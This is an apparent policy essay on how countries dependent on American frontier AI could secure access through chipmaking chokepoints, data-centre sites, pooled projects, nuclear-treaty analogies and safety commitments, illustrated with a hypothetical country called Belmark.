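Fear of falling behind seems to affect what governments ask for more than whether they sign. India signed neither autumn text, though its prime minister had called at Evian for both common standards and access to the best models. Norway wants both oversight and alternatives. In March 2026, it agreed to work with Canada on digital sovereignty, and its digital minister said the aim was to have "robust options" in AI, according to the Norwegian government's *Norway collaborating with Canada on digital sovereignty and AI* (2026).

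The best evidence that domestic politics affects a country's position comes from countries that changed theirs. The United States signed in Seoul in May 2024 and refused in Paris nine months later. It had a new president by then, but its companies, allies and income were much the same, and adoption can't have changed enough to explain the reversal. Britain hosted the Bletchley summit, refused to sign in Paris in 2025 and joined the Paris Call in 2026, each time under a different prime minister.

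Governments may also prefer declarations they helped to write. France stayed out of the Nordic-led call and then launched its own. Britain also stayed out, in the same week that its prime minister, Andy Burnham, said he wanted to broker a global AI agreement during Britain's G20 presidency (Stanciuc, 2026, *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*).

The United Arab Emirates, Singapore, Norway and Ireland use AI heavily but have no frontier developer, so any effect of adoption on their positions should be easiest to see. All four signed the September call, but only Norway signed the Paris Call. They also have other interests. Ireland hosts the European headquarters of several American technology companies, and the Emirates are building large data centres with American partners. Their governments might want good relations with developers, credible safety rules or both, even if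 their own people used AI much less.

### Rules in twenty middle powers

Domestic law is a better test of commitment than a declaration, because a law can place burdens on someone. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) covers the rules of 19 countries and territories and the European Union. None of these jurisdictions hosts a company that has used more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations to train a model. The sample includes rich economies such as Japan and Singapore, and poorer ones such as Kenya, Nigeria and Peru.

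Five researchers searched official sources between 8 June and 30 July 2026 and read the original texts rather than summaries. They looked for rules on general-purpose AI, the kind behind assistants, in four areas:

- assessing risks to a whole sector or society
- testing models or checking developers' claims about them
- banning certain uses or abilities, and detecting breaches
- reporting serious incidents

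When the researchers completed a search and found nothing, they recorded an absence. Most lists of AI laws, by contrast, don't distinguish countries with no rule from countries nobody has examined.

Sixteen of the 20 jurisdictions had provisions in at least three of the four areas, and eleven had provisions in all four, but only five had more than one provision in each. Only 22 per cent of all the provisions were in binding law. Bans were nearly four times as likely to cover what people do with a system as what the system can do, so authorities would usually have to wait until somebody misused a system before they could act.

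Existing regulators do much of the work. Four in five of the bodies involved had mandates that predated general-purpose AI, and incident reports often go through channels built for other purposes. If Belmark followed this pattern, a hospital might have to report a harmful discharge letter to the health regulator, while the model's developer would have no duty to report anything.

Schwab and colleagues found no jurisdiction outside the European Union with a binding duty on developers to have their models evaluated. Their sample included Australia, Canada, Kenya, Singapore, South Africa and the United Arab Emirates. Less than two months after the study's search ended, all six signed the September call for mandatory testing, which none of them had imposed at home, perhaps because each doubted that it could do so alone.

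The study didn't compare rules with adoption, but some of its cases suggest the link is weak. Kenya and Nigeria are drafting some of the most demanding duties on AI providers in the sample, even though Nigerians use far less Claude per person than people in Singapore. But such duties are much easier to draft than to enforce, and Nigeria has less to lose if a developer withdraws its product.

The researchers chose jurisdictions partly by which languages they could read, and they left out military rules and companies' voluntary commitments. Their count also doesn't measure how well anyone enforces the rules.

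### Can customers influence developers?

One view is that customers' positions hardly matter, because a few companies and two governments make the decisions. Chesterman points out that a small number of firms largely decide what frontier AI to build, how fast to build it, which safeguards to add and when to release it. In a paper that Schwab and colleagues summarise, Chatham House sees little prospect of meaningful coordination between states while companies hold the data on what models can do and great powers are rivals, at least until an AI crisis crosses borders.

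Leicht makes the most direct case against middle powers. He argues that international agreements can't bind an American government that sees control over its AI industry as a strategic necessity. He also argues that the European Union has repeatedly delayed parts of its AI Act and would find it politically difficult to enforce the rest against frontier developers. He advises governments to focus on how people use models in their own countries.

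One argument for the opposing view is that developers need customers. In Anthropic's September 2025 figures, nearly four-fifths of Claude use came from outside the United States, though the foreign share of Anthropic's income could be quite different. Chesterman also stresses that states still have great power over markets, infrastructure and the companies.

Whether this power reaches beyond a country's borders depends partly on the kind of rule. When the European Union tightened its privacy law, many firms rebuilt their data systems and used them everywhere, because running two systems would have cost more. Schwab and colleagues describe the argument of a researcher named Christoph, who doubts that this will happen with AI because a developer can sell the same model worldwide and write extra risk reports only for European customers, which costs little once it has built the model. By contrast,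 Iradukunda argued in 2025 that the safety measures in the Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI apply to the model itself. Making a separate model for each market would be expensive, so the companies that have signed the code would tend to follow it everywhere.

Both could be right about different rules. If Belmark required a report on each model's risks, users elsewhere would gain little. If it required developers to remove dangerous knowledge during training, they would probably have to remove it for everyone or leave Belmark's market. But many safeguards are filters outside the model, and a developer could turn them on only for users in Belmark. A criminal in another country could then use the same model without the filter, perhaps against Belmark.

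Belmark's market would also be too small to make most developers retrain a model. A large group of customers might succeed if they all demanded the same thing, but only five governments appear on both the September and Paris lists: Bahrain, Canada, Finland, the Netherlands and Norway.

The Paris Call shows that foreign governments can get promises from American developers without the American government's participation. Anthropic, OpenAI and Microsoft signed, but Washington did not. The promises are weak, and an order from Washington could override them, as one in June overrode Anthropic's contracts with its customers. Still, the companies evidently saw some value in making commitments to governments that don't regulate them.

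Schwab and colleagues see a narrower role for middle powers acting individually. They doubt that these states can write binding treaties for frontier laboratories, but think they can build what a treaty would need in practice, such as shared testing methods and reporting channels. Three days after the launch of the Paris Call, Britain and Norway signed a letter of intent to explore some of this work. According to Xinhua's *Norway, Britain agree to deepen AI cooperation* (2026), Norway's national AI hub will seek closer cooperation with Britain's AI Security Institute on testing models and assessing their risks. The letter isn't binding, and the two bodies will still need developers to give them access to the models.

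## What can dependent countries trade for access, and could safety commitments be part of the deal?

Britain and Norway can ask developers to let them test a model, but the developers can refuse. Refusing would be harder if the two countries controlled something that the developers or the American government needed. Some dependent countries have this leverage because they make the machines used to produce AI chips, have spare electricity or buy a lot of AI. To get secure access to AI assistants, they could offer their machines, electricity or business, or threaten to withhold them. They could also offer to accept safety rules, much as most countries gave up the right to build nuclear weapons in a treaty that promised them help with nuclear power.

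### Chips and the machines that make them

A chokepoint is a step in a supply chain that only a few suppliers can perform. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the extreme ultraviolet machines that print the most advanced chips (Chatham House, *How middle powers can weather US and Chinese AI dominance*, 2026). Taiwan's TSMC manufactures chips for Nvidia, South Korean companies make most of the fast memory that AI chips need, and Japan supplies wafers and materials. In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Haydn Belfield compares the AI chip supply chain with the nuclear one. Each item on the main international list of sensitive nuclear goods has 6 to 59 manufacturers, while many steps in making AI chips have only one to three.

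Suppose the Netherlands told Washington that ASML would ship no more machines until Dutch hospitals got their assistants back. The threat would work slowly. Machines already in Taiwan would keep printing chips while spare parts lasted, so a shortage might take months or years, whereas the American government can have a closed model switched off within hours. TSMC would suffer before any American developer did, and ASML would lose sales. Washington could also retaliate against ASML, because the company makes the light sources for these machines in San Diego. South Korea could act faster by withholding memory, although Micron, an American company, makes some too.

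No middle power appears to have used export controls to get access to AI. The Netherlands has kept ASML's most advanced machines out of China since 2019, but it did so at Washington's urging. Japan came closer in July 2019, during a dispute over compensation for Koreans forced to work for Japanese companies in the Second World War. It tightened controls on three chemicals that South Korean firms used to make chips and screens, officially for security reasons. The South Koreans found other suppliers and made more of the chemicals themselves, and Japanese companies lost business. Japan lifted the controls in 2023, after a new South Korean president had proposed paying the victims from a Korean fund.

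China had more success with rare earths, a group of metals used in magnets and electronics. In October 2025 it announced broad export controls on them, and three weeks later the United States agreed to a truce that lowered some tariffs and suspended a new American export rule. But China refines most of the world's rare earths and can withstand far more retaliation than the Netherlands.

Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) advises Europe, Japan and South Korea against using their chip industries to apply pressure, because this would invite the confrontation they want to avoid. They may not need to threaten anyone, because in Nash's formula the American side's outside option is worse if it needs Dutch machines, even if nobody mentions them.

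### Electricity and sites

Developers want data centres quickly. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) estimates that opening a year late would cost an illustrative 100-megawatt American data centre more than $500 million over its lifetime. In its financial model, speed matters more than energy prices or tax breaks. If Belmark has spare grid capacity and can issue permits a year sooner than other countries, it has something valuable to offer. But its own factories couldn't then use that electricity, and residents may object to the buildings or to higher bills.

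According to Chatham House, the United Arab Emirates used its capital, energy and location to become the first foreign partner in Stargate, an American programme to build huge data centres, and gained access to advanced models. That access may not be secure. The June 2026 order concerned Anthropic, which wasn't the Emirates' partner, but it covered every foreign national and made no exception for countries that hosted American data centres.

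A host country's bargaining power can grow once the investor has paid for the site, as the economist Raymond Vernon observed of mines and oil wells in *Sovereignty at Bay* (1971). Belmark could likewise threaten to cut off electricity to a finished data centre, but the developer could move its models elsewhere over the internet, whereas a mining company can't move its mine. The chips would also lose much of their value within a few years, so Belmark's bargaining power would fade unless the developer kept investing.

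### Customers and regulation

A country can threaten to stop buying AI or to keep a developer out of its market. Carrying out either threat would deprive its own people of assistants, which would do the most harm in countries that use them heavily.

Restricting market access has won concessions from an AI company. To get Italy's 2023 ban on ChatGPT lifted, OpenAI added privacy notices, age checks and a way for people to object to the use of their data in training. But pressure on American companies can fail when their government responds. In June 2025, President Trump broke off trade talks with Canada over a tax on large digital companies, and Canada dropped the tax two days later. The cases differ because OpenAI wanted its Italian customers back, while Trump could hurt Canadian exporters who had nothing to do with the tax.

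Forethought, a research organisation, suggests that countries can discourage cut-offs by using more frontier AI and investing in the companies that make it, which would give developers more reason to defend them. But if Belmark doubled its use, it would also lose roughly twice as much in a cut-off, and a developer's shareholders can't overrule an export order. Brookings is similarly doubtful about regulation, calling rules without independent capability "dependence management".

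### Turning to China

On 13 June, the day after the American order, the Chinese company Z.ai released an open-weight model, GLM-5.2, and marketed it as access without borders, according to Lawfare. The German Marshall Fund's *Frontier AI and Cybersecurity* cites reports that leading Chinese models can do most of what Fable 5 does. Belmark could therefore tell Washington that it will move its tax office to a Chinese model unless its access is secure. Forethought considers this the only alternative that would give middle powers much leverage, and says they would ultimately have to threaten to sell chips and chipmaking equipment to China instead of the United States. It concedes that governments are now far from willing to discuss this.

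Carrying out the threat would be politically damaging. Brookings cites a Reuters report about a draft State Department letter to 35 governments that had signed an American statement on AI. The draft said joining Pax Silica, the American-led technology group, was incompatible with joining "duplicative initiatives" that conflicted with it. Reuters couldn't determine whether or when the department would send it. Kazakhstan has already joined both Pax Silica and a Chinese-led AI organisation launched in July 2026 with 29 founding members.

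Belmark might also exchange one dependence for another. In *The Awareness Gap*, Leicht warns that countries securing too little computing power now may later accept Chinese-built infrastructure that is hard to switch away from. Downloaded weights carry less of this risk.

### Four scenarios

The value of these assets depends on how AI develops. *How Middle Powers Can Survive the AI Race* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026) builds four scenarios from the speed of progress and the size of the frontier premium: Chokepoint World, Tiered Access, Transform or Die, and Adopt for Advantage.

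In Chokepoint World, progress is fast and the premium is large. One company or a small group has systems that nobody else can copy, and the American government has the means and motive to restrict them. Belmark would need to supply something the United States couldn't easily replace. If the premium were small, Belmark could run a cheap model nearly as good as the best, and it would gain more from reorganising its hospitals than from paying for guaranteed access. Faster progress would give it less time to reorganise.

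Winter-Levy and colleagues acknowledge that the two variables are linked and that the world may move between scenarios. In practice, the premium also differs from task to task, so Belmark's hospitals and the people defending its networks could be in different scenarios. The paper's advice to look for leverage at chokepoints is meant to hold in almost every scenario, but few countries control a chokepoint like ASML.

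### Adopt, build or pool

*The Race Worth Winning* (Leicht and Ball, 2026) argues that middle powers can still win the race to put frontier AI to good use in their governments and economies. The main objection is that this makes them more dependent on AI they don't control. The Foundation for American Innovation's summary of the paper lists how to guarantee lasting access as an open question. Four months after the paper was published, the June order made that question much more urgent.

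Leicht then worked out what independence would cost. Leicht (2026), in *The Moonshot*, describes a joint project to build a frontier model, probably led by the European Union, Canada and Australia. He stresses that the figures are rough guesses:

| Item | Cost over four years ($ billion) |
|---|---|
| AI chips and data centres | 275–300 |
| Payments to limit public opposition | 80 |
| Staff | 65 |
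| Buying existing AI companies | 25 |
| Renting computers in the meantime | 25 |
| Energy | 13 |
| American coding agents | 3 |

These add up to about $500 billion, or roughly half a per cent of the three members' combined output each year. Raising the money may be easier than getting the chips, because the project would need about three million advanced American ones and Washington could refuse to sell them. Leicht proposes a "coercion shield", in which the members would threaten to withhold chipmaking machines and materials if the Americans withheld chips. In an interview with Reed (2026), Leicht adds that the United States could retaliate with tariffs or by ending intelligence cooperation, and that probably no treasury in the world would happily pay its share. He doesn't expect the project to happen, and still prefers deals with the United States.

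The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative (2025) is more hopeful, arguing that pooled computing power could probably produce frontier models within a few years, though staying at the frontier would take much more investment. It also notes that 87 of the 100 most-cited AI researchers come from, or work in, countries other than the United States and China. That figure makes the task look easier than it is, because it includes people from other countries who have long worked in the United States and would have to be persuaded to leave. The blogger guywj, in *The Future's Not Set*, admires Leicht's essay but worries that an all-or-nothing price could become a reason to do nothing.

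Brookings recommends pooling on a smaller scale. Middle powers would share big training runs, computers and testing, and concentrate on AI for factories, hospitals, railways and power grids, where buyers care about who controls the system. Governments would commit to buying from one another's companies. Brookings acknowledges that this would still cost several hundred billion dollars, while existing European and national funds could plausibly supply tens of billions. The countries would also still depend on American chips. Japan's Noetra project, which Brookings considers a promising start, plans to use about 27,500 Nvidia processors.

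Chatham House presents three alternatives to pooling: specialising in one part of the supply chain, aligning with a superpower, or hedging by using several suppliers. Specialising means guessing which part will matter in the 2030s, and a foreign company may buy the firm that succeeds, as Google did with Britain's DeepMind in 2014. Hedging takes skilled staff and may make every supplier suspicious. Alignment is quicker and cheaper, but the junior partner has little protection if the superpower's priorities change. *“Middle Power Leverage” is Vassalage with Better Branding* (Caffarra, 2026) makes a similar objection to Leicht's more recent idea of combining European industry with American frontier models, which Caffarra expects would make Europe more captive to American companies.

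### The nuclear bargain

Countries with no chokepoint might be able to offer restraint. The model is the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons, which opened for signature in 1968 and took effect in 1970. It let five countries that had already tested nuclear weapons keep them, and in exchange they promised to negotiate in good faith towards disarmament. All other members promised never to acquire nuclear weapons and to let the IAEA inspect their nuclear material. In return, they kept the right to use nuclear technology for peaceful purposes, and members that could help promised to share equipment, materials and knowledge.

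President John F. Kennedy feared in 1963 that there might be 15 or 20 nuclear powers by 1975. There are nine today. South Africa dismantled its six bombs and joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1991. But Iraq and Libya ran secret weapons programmes as members, and North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003 and tested a bomb three years later. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined. In 2008, the main nuclear suppliers agreed to trade with India anyway, which gave it much of the civilian nuclear access that the treaty offers without requiring it to give up its weapons. The five original nuclear powers still have theirs.

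It is hard to say how much the offer of civilian nuclear technology influenced countries' decisions to forgo nuclear weapons under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. About 190 countries belong to the treaty and only about 30 have nuclear power stations, so most members have never used the most valuable part of the offer. West Germany and Japan did want nuclear power, but they also had American military protection. Many other members had no realistic prospect of building a bomb and gave up little by promising not to.

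Sharing the technology also risked helping countries build weapons. The plutonium in India's first nuclear test, in 1974, came from a research reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful use. Matthew Fuhrmann's *Spreading Temptation* (2009) found that countries receiving civilian nuclear help were more likely to start weapons programmes, especially if they faced military threats. Nicholas Miller's *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation* (2017) found no significant link between having a nuclear power programme and acquiring weapons. Miller argues that such programmes make secret work easier to detect and sanctions more damaging. The studies measure different things, and both could be right if the danger depends mainly on the kind of help countries receive.

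### Benefit sharing and a treaty for chips

Dennis, Manning and colleagues (2025), in *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing*, examine how a similar exchange might work for AI. Benefit sharing means helping other countries get AI's economic and social benefits, and they describe three forms:

- sharing the means of making AI, such as computing power, data and skilled people
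- sharing access to finished systems, through apps, programming interfaces or open-weight models
- sharing the money, for example part of developers' profits or of the taxes on them

Money is safer to share than computing power or model access because it doesn't directly give the recipient AI capabilities that could be misused, but it leaves the recipient as dependent on foreign AI as before. Computing power offers the most independence but could also help a country train a dangerous model. Access through a programming interface falls between the two in both risk and independence, because the developer can monitor for misuse but can also end the service.

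Dennis and colleagues see five problems with sharing AI's benefits between countries. Markets may spread the benefits anyway, and governments may not agree on terms. Wider access could put dangerous abilities in more hands or intensify competition between developers. Leading states may not want to share with potential rivals, and powerful states could use the benefits to force weaker ones into unrelated concessions. The researchers recommend starting with low-risk help, such as basic digital infrastructure.

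Belfield proposes tying access directly to safety rules. An International AI Agency would both promote access and monitor safeguards, as the IAEA does for nuclear power. Under a separate Secure Chips Agreement, only countries that followed the safeguards could import the most advanced chips. Governments would begin with a register of chips, then add random audits and later build monitoring features into the chips. The plan assumes better models will keep needing more computing power.

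Nuclear inspectors can measure how enriched uranium is, and power stations generally need far less enrichment than bombs. Inspecting AI is harder in this respect, because the same model can help a nurse write a letter and a criminal write malicious code, and many of the chips that run a model can also train one.

A promise not to train a frontier model would not restrain Belmark, which was never going to train one. A supplier state would gain more from other promises, such as to track imported chips, protect model weights from theft and report incidents in Belmark's hospitals.

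### How adoption changes the deal

Suppose again that assistants support 10 of Belmark's national output of 100 and 2 of Arland's. Each year, a supplier state has a 10 per cent chance of cutting off access for the whole year, and substitutes could replace three-quarters of the lost output. A fully reliable guarantee of access would be worth 0.1 × 10 × 0.25, or 0.25 a year, to Belmark and 0.05 a year to Arland. If the deal instead paid for internet connections, computers and training that added 0.5 a year to Arland's output, Arland would value it ten times as much as the guarantee. Belmark already has those things and might pay nothing for them.

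The two countries therefore want different deals, and Arland has less to offer. It has no large data centres or chip factories, and it lacks the bargaining power that won India help from the Multilateral Fund. A supplier state might still help Arland for other reasons, such as keeping Chinese companies out of its market. Leicht's *AI Grand Strategy & The Rest of the World* describes how a great power could demand exclusivity, along with natural resources or manufacturing capacity, in exchange for AI. Arland would then get its assistants by taking sides, which would not improve safety.

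Belmark has more to offer, but it may see the same deal as a threat, because its hospitals could lose the assistants they already use if it refused. It would probably sign, then start paying for substitutes so that it couldn't be pressured this way again.

### Promises that are hard to break

A guarantee is worth less if the supplier may break it. Suppose the deal's safety duties cost Belmark 0.2 a year. Belmark should accept them in return for the reliable guarantee, which is worth 0.25. If it thinks the supplier would break the promise half the time, the guarantee is worth only 0.125, and Belmark should refuse.

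The risk is greatest when one side gives up something it can't get back. In 1994, Ukraine agreed to give up the Soviet nuclear weapons on its territory, and Russia, the United States and Britain promised to respect its borders. By the time Russia seized Crimea in 2014, the warheads had been gone for almost 20 years. Belmark could make its duties lapse if its access ended, but everyone else would then lose whatever protection those duties gave them.

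Nuclear power offers a better precedent. The IAEA owns a reserve of reactor fuel in Kazakhstan, and members that have complied with inspections can buy from it if their supply fails for political reasons. An AI equivalent might be an international body that kept a recent model on its own servers and ran it for any compliant country that had lost access. The body would have to replace the model regularly, since it would become outdated much faster than reactor fuel, and developers would worry about theft. Forethought mentions a far more drastic idea, under which allies could destroy American data centres if Washington broke a promise of access. That threat could start a war, and Washington has little reason to accept such terms while it can refuse the deal.

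Irrevocable access creates its own safety problem. Nobody could withdraw downloaded weights after discovering that a model helped people make biological weapons, and thieves could try to steal every extra copy. In the transcript published by 80,000 Hours, Leicht doubts that Washington would accept a plan to undercut American companies with an open model after about four months, partly because terrorists and hostile states would get the model too.

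A narrower promise would avoid some of this. The supplier could guarantee a service good enough for hospital letters and tax returns, rather than access to any particular model. If it had to withdraw a dangerous model, it would withdraw it from its own citizens too and keep an older model running for everyone. Most of Anthropic's customers had roughly that protection in June, though nobody had promised it.

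### Pressing for limits together

Bargains like these mostly restrain countries that aren't building frontier models. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* proposes restraining the countries that are building them too, but it relies on the United States and China to lead the coalition. Some campaigners think middle powers should start without those two countries. They propose a treaty whose members would stop exporting AI hardware to non-members and stop buying AI services from them, then impose sanctions if a country kept pursuing superintelligence. The treaty would take effect once its members accounted for 20 per cent of world economic output and 20 per cent of world population.

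Rich countries could meet the first condition fairly easily. The European Union, Britain, Japan, South Korea, Canada and Australia have more than a fifth of world output but only about 9 per cent of the population. They would need India, or several countries the size of Indonesia, Nigeria and Brazil, to make up the shortfall in population. Countries that use AI less would therefore have something to offer, and could ask for help with AI adoption in return for joining.

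The ban on buying AI services would hurt heavy users most. On the figures above, Belmark would lose 2.5 a year without access, and Arland would lose 0.5. If each would lose 100 in a disaster, the treaty would have to cut the yearly chance of one by at least 2.5 percentage points to be worthwhile for Belmark, and by at least half a point for Arland. Belmark might accept that loss if it thought the danger was extreme, but it would also have to believe that the ban would stop the superpowers.

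There are good reasons to doubt that a coalition of dependent countries could enforce limits on the major powers. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) supports cooperation over competition, but finds few concrete proposals for enforcing such limits and treats severe economic sanctions as the obvious starting point. Washington could offer one member cheap chips and guaranteed access in return for leaving the coalition, and threaten another's security. A government that expected superintelligence to make it dominant might put up with years of sanctions. The columnist Gideon Rachman argues in *The trouble with the middle powers project* (The Straits Times, 2026) that smaller nations are already dangerously dependent and that American and Chinese dominance of AI will make this worse. Forethought thinks middle powers should demand a pause if the United States is heading for total dominance, but it acknowledges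 that Washington might refuse and expects their leverage to shrink the longer they wait.

Dependent countries' motives could be another obstacle. Leicht suggests that countries with poor prospects in an AI-driven economy may try to slow AI down for that reason alone. American officials could then dismiss a sincere safety warning as an attempt to protect struggling industries.

The threat to withhold chipmaking machines is also hard to use twice. If the Netherlands used it to win guaranteed access for its hospitals, it would have promised to keep shipping the machines and could no longer withhold them to demand a pause. It could ask for both at once, but Washington would find both much harder to grant.

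The Netherlands, Japan, Taiwan and South Korea could make a smaller demand by agreeing to supply chip factories only if they registered every advanced AI chip and recorded who bought it. Hospitals everywhere would keep their assistants, so heavy users would have little reason to object. The register would show where the chips were, but the four governments would still need American and Chinese permission to inspect the data centres and find out how the chips were being used.
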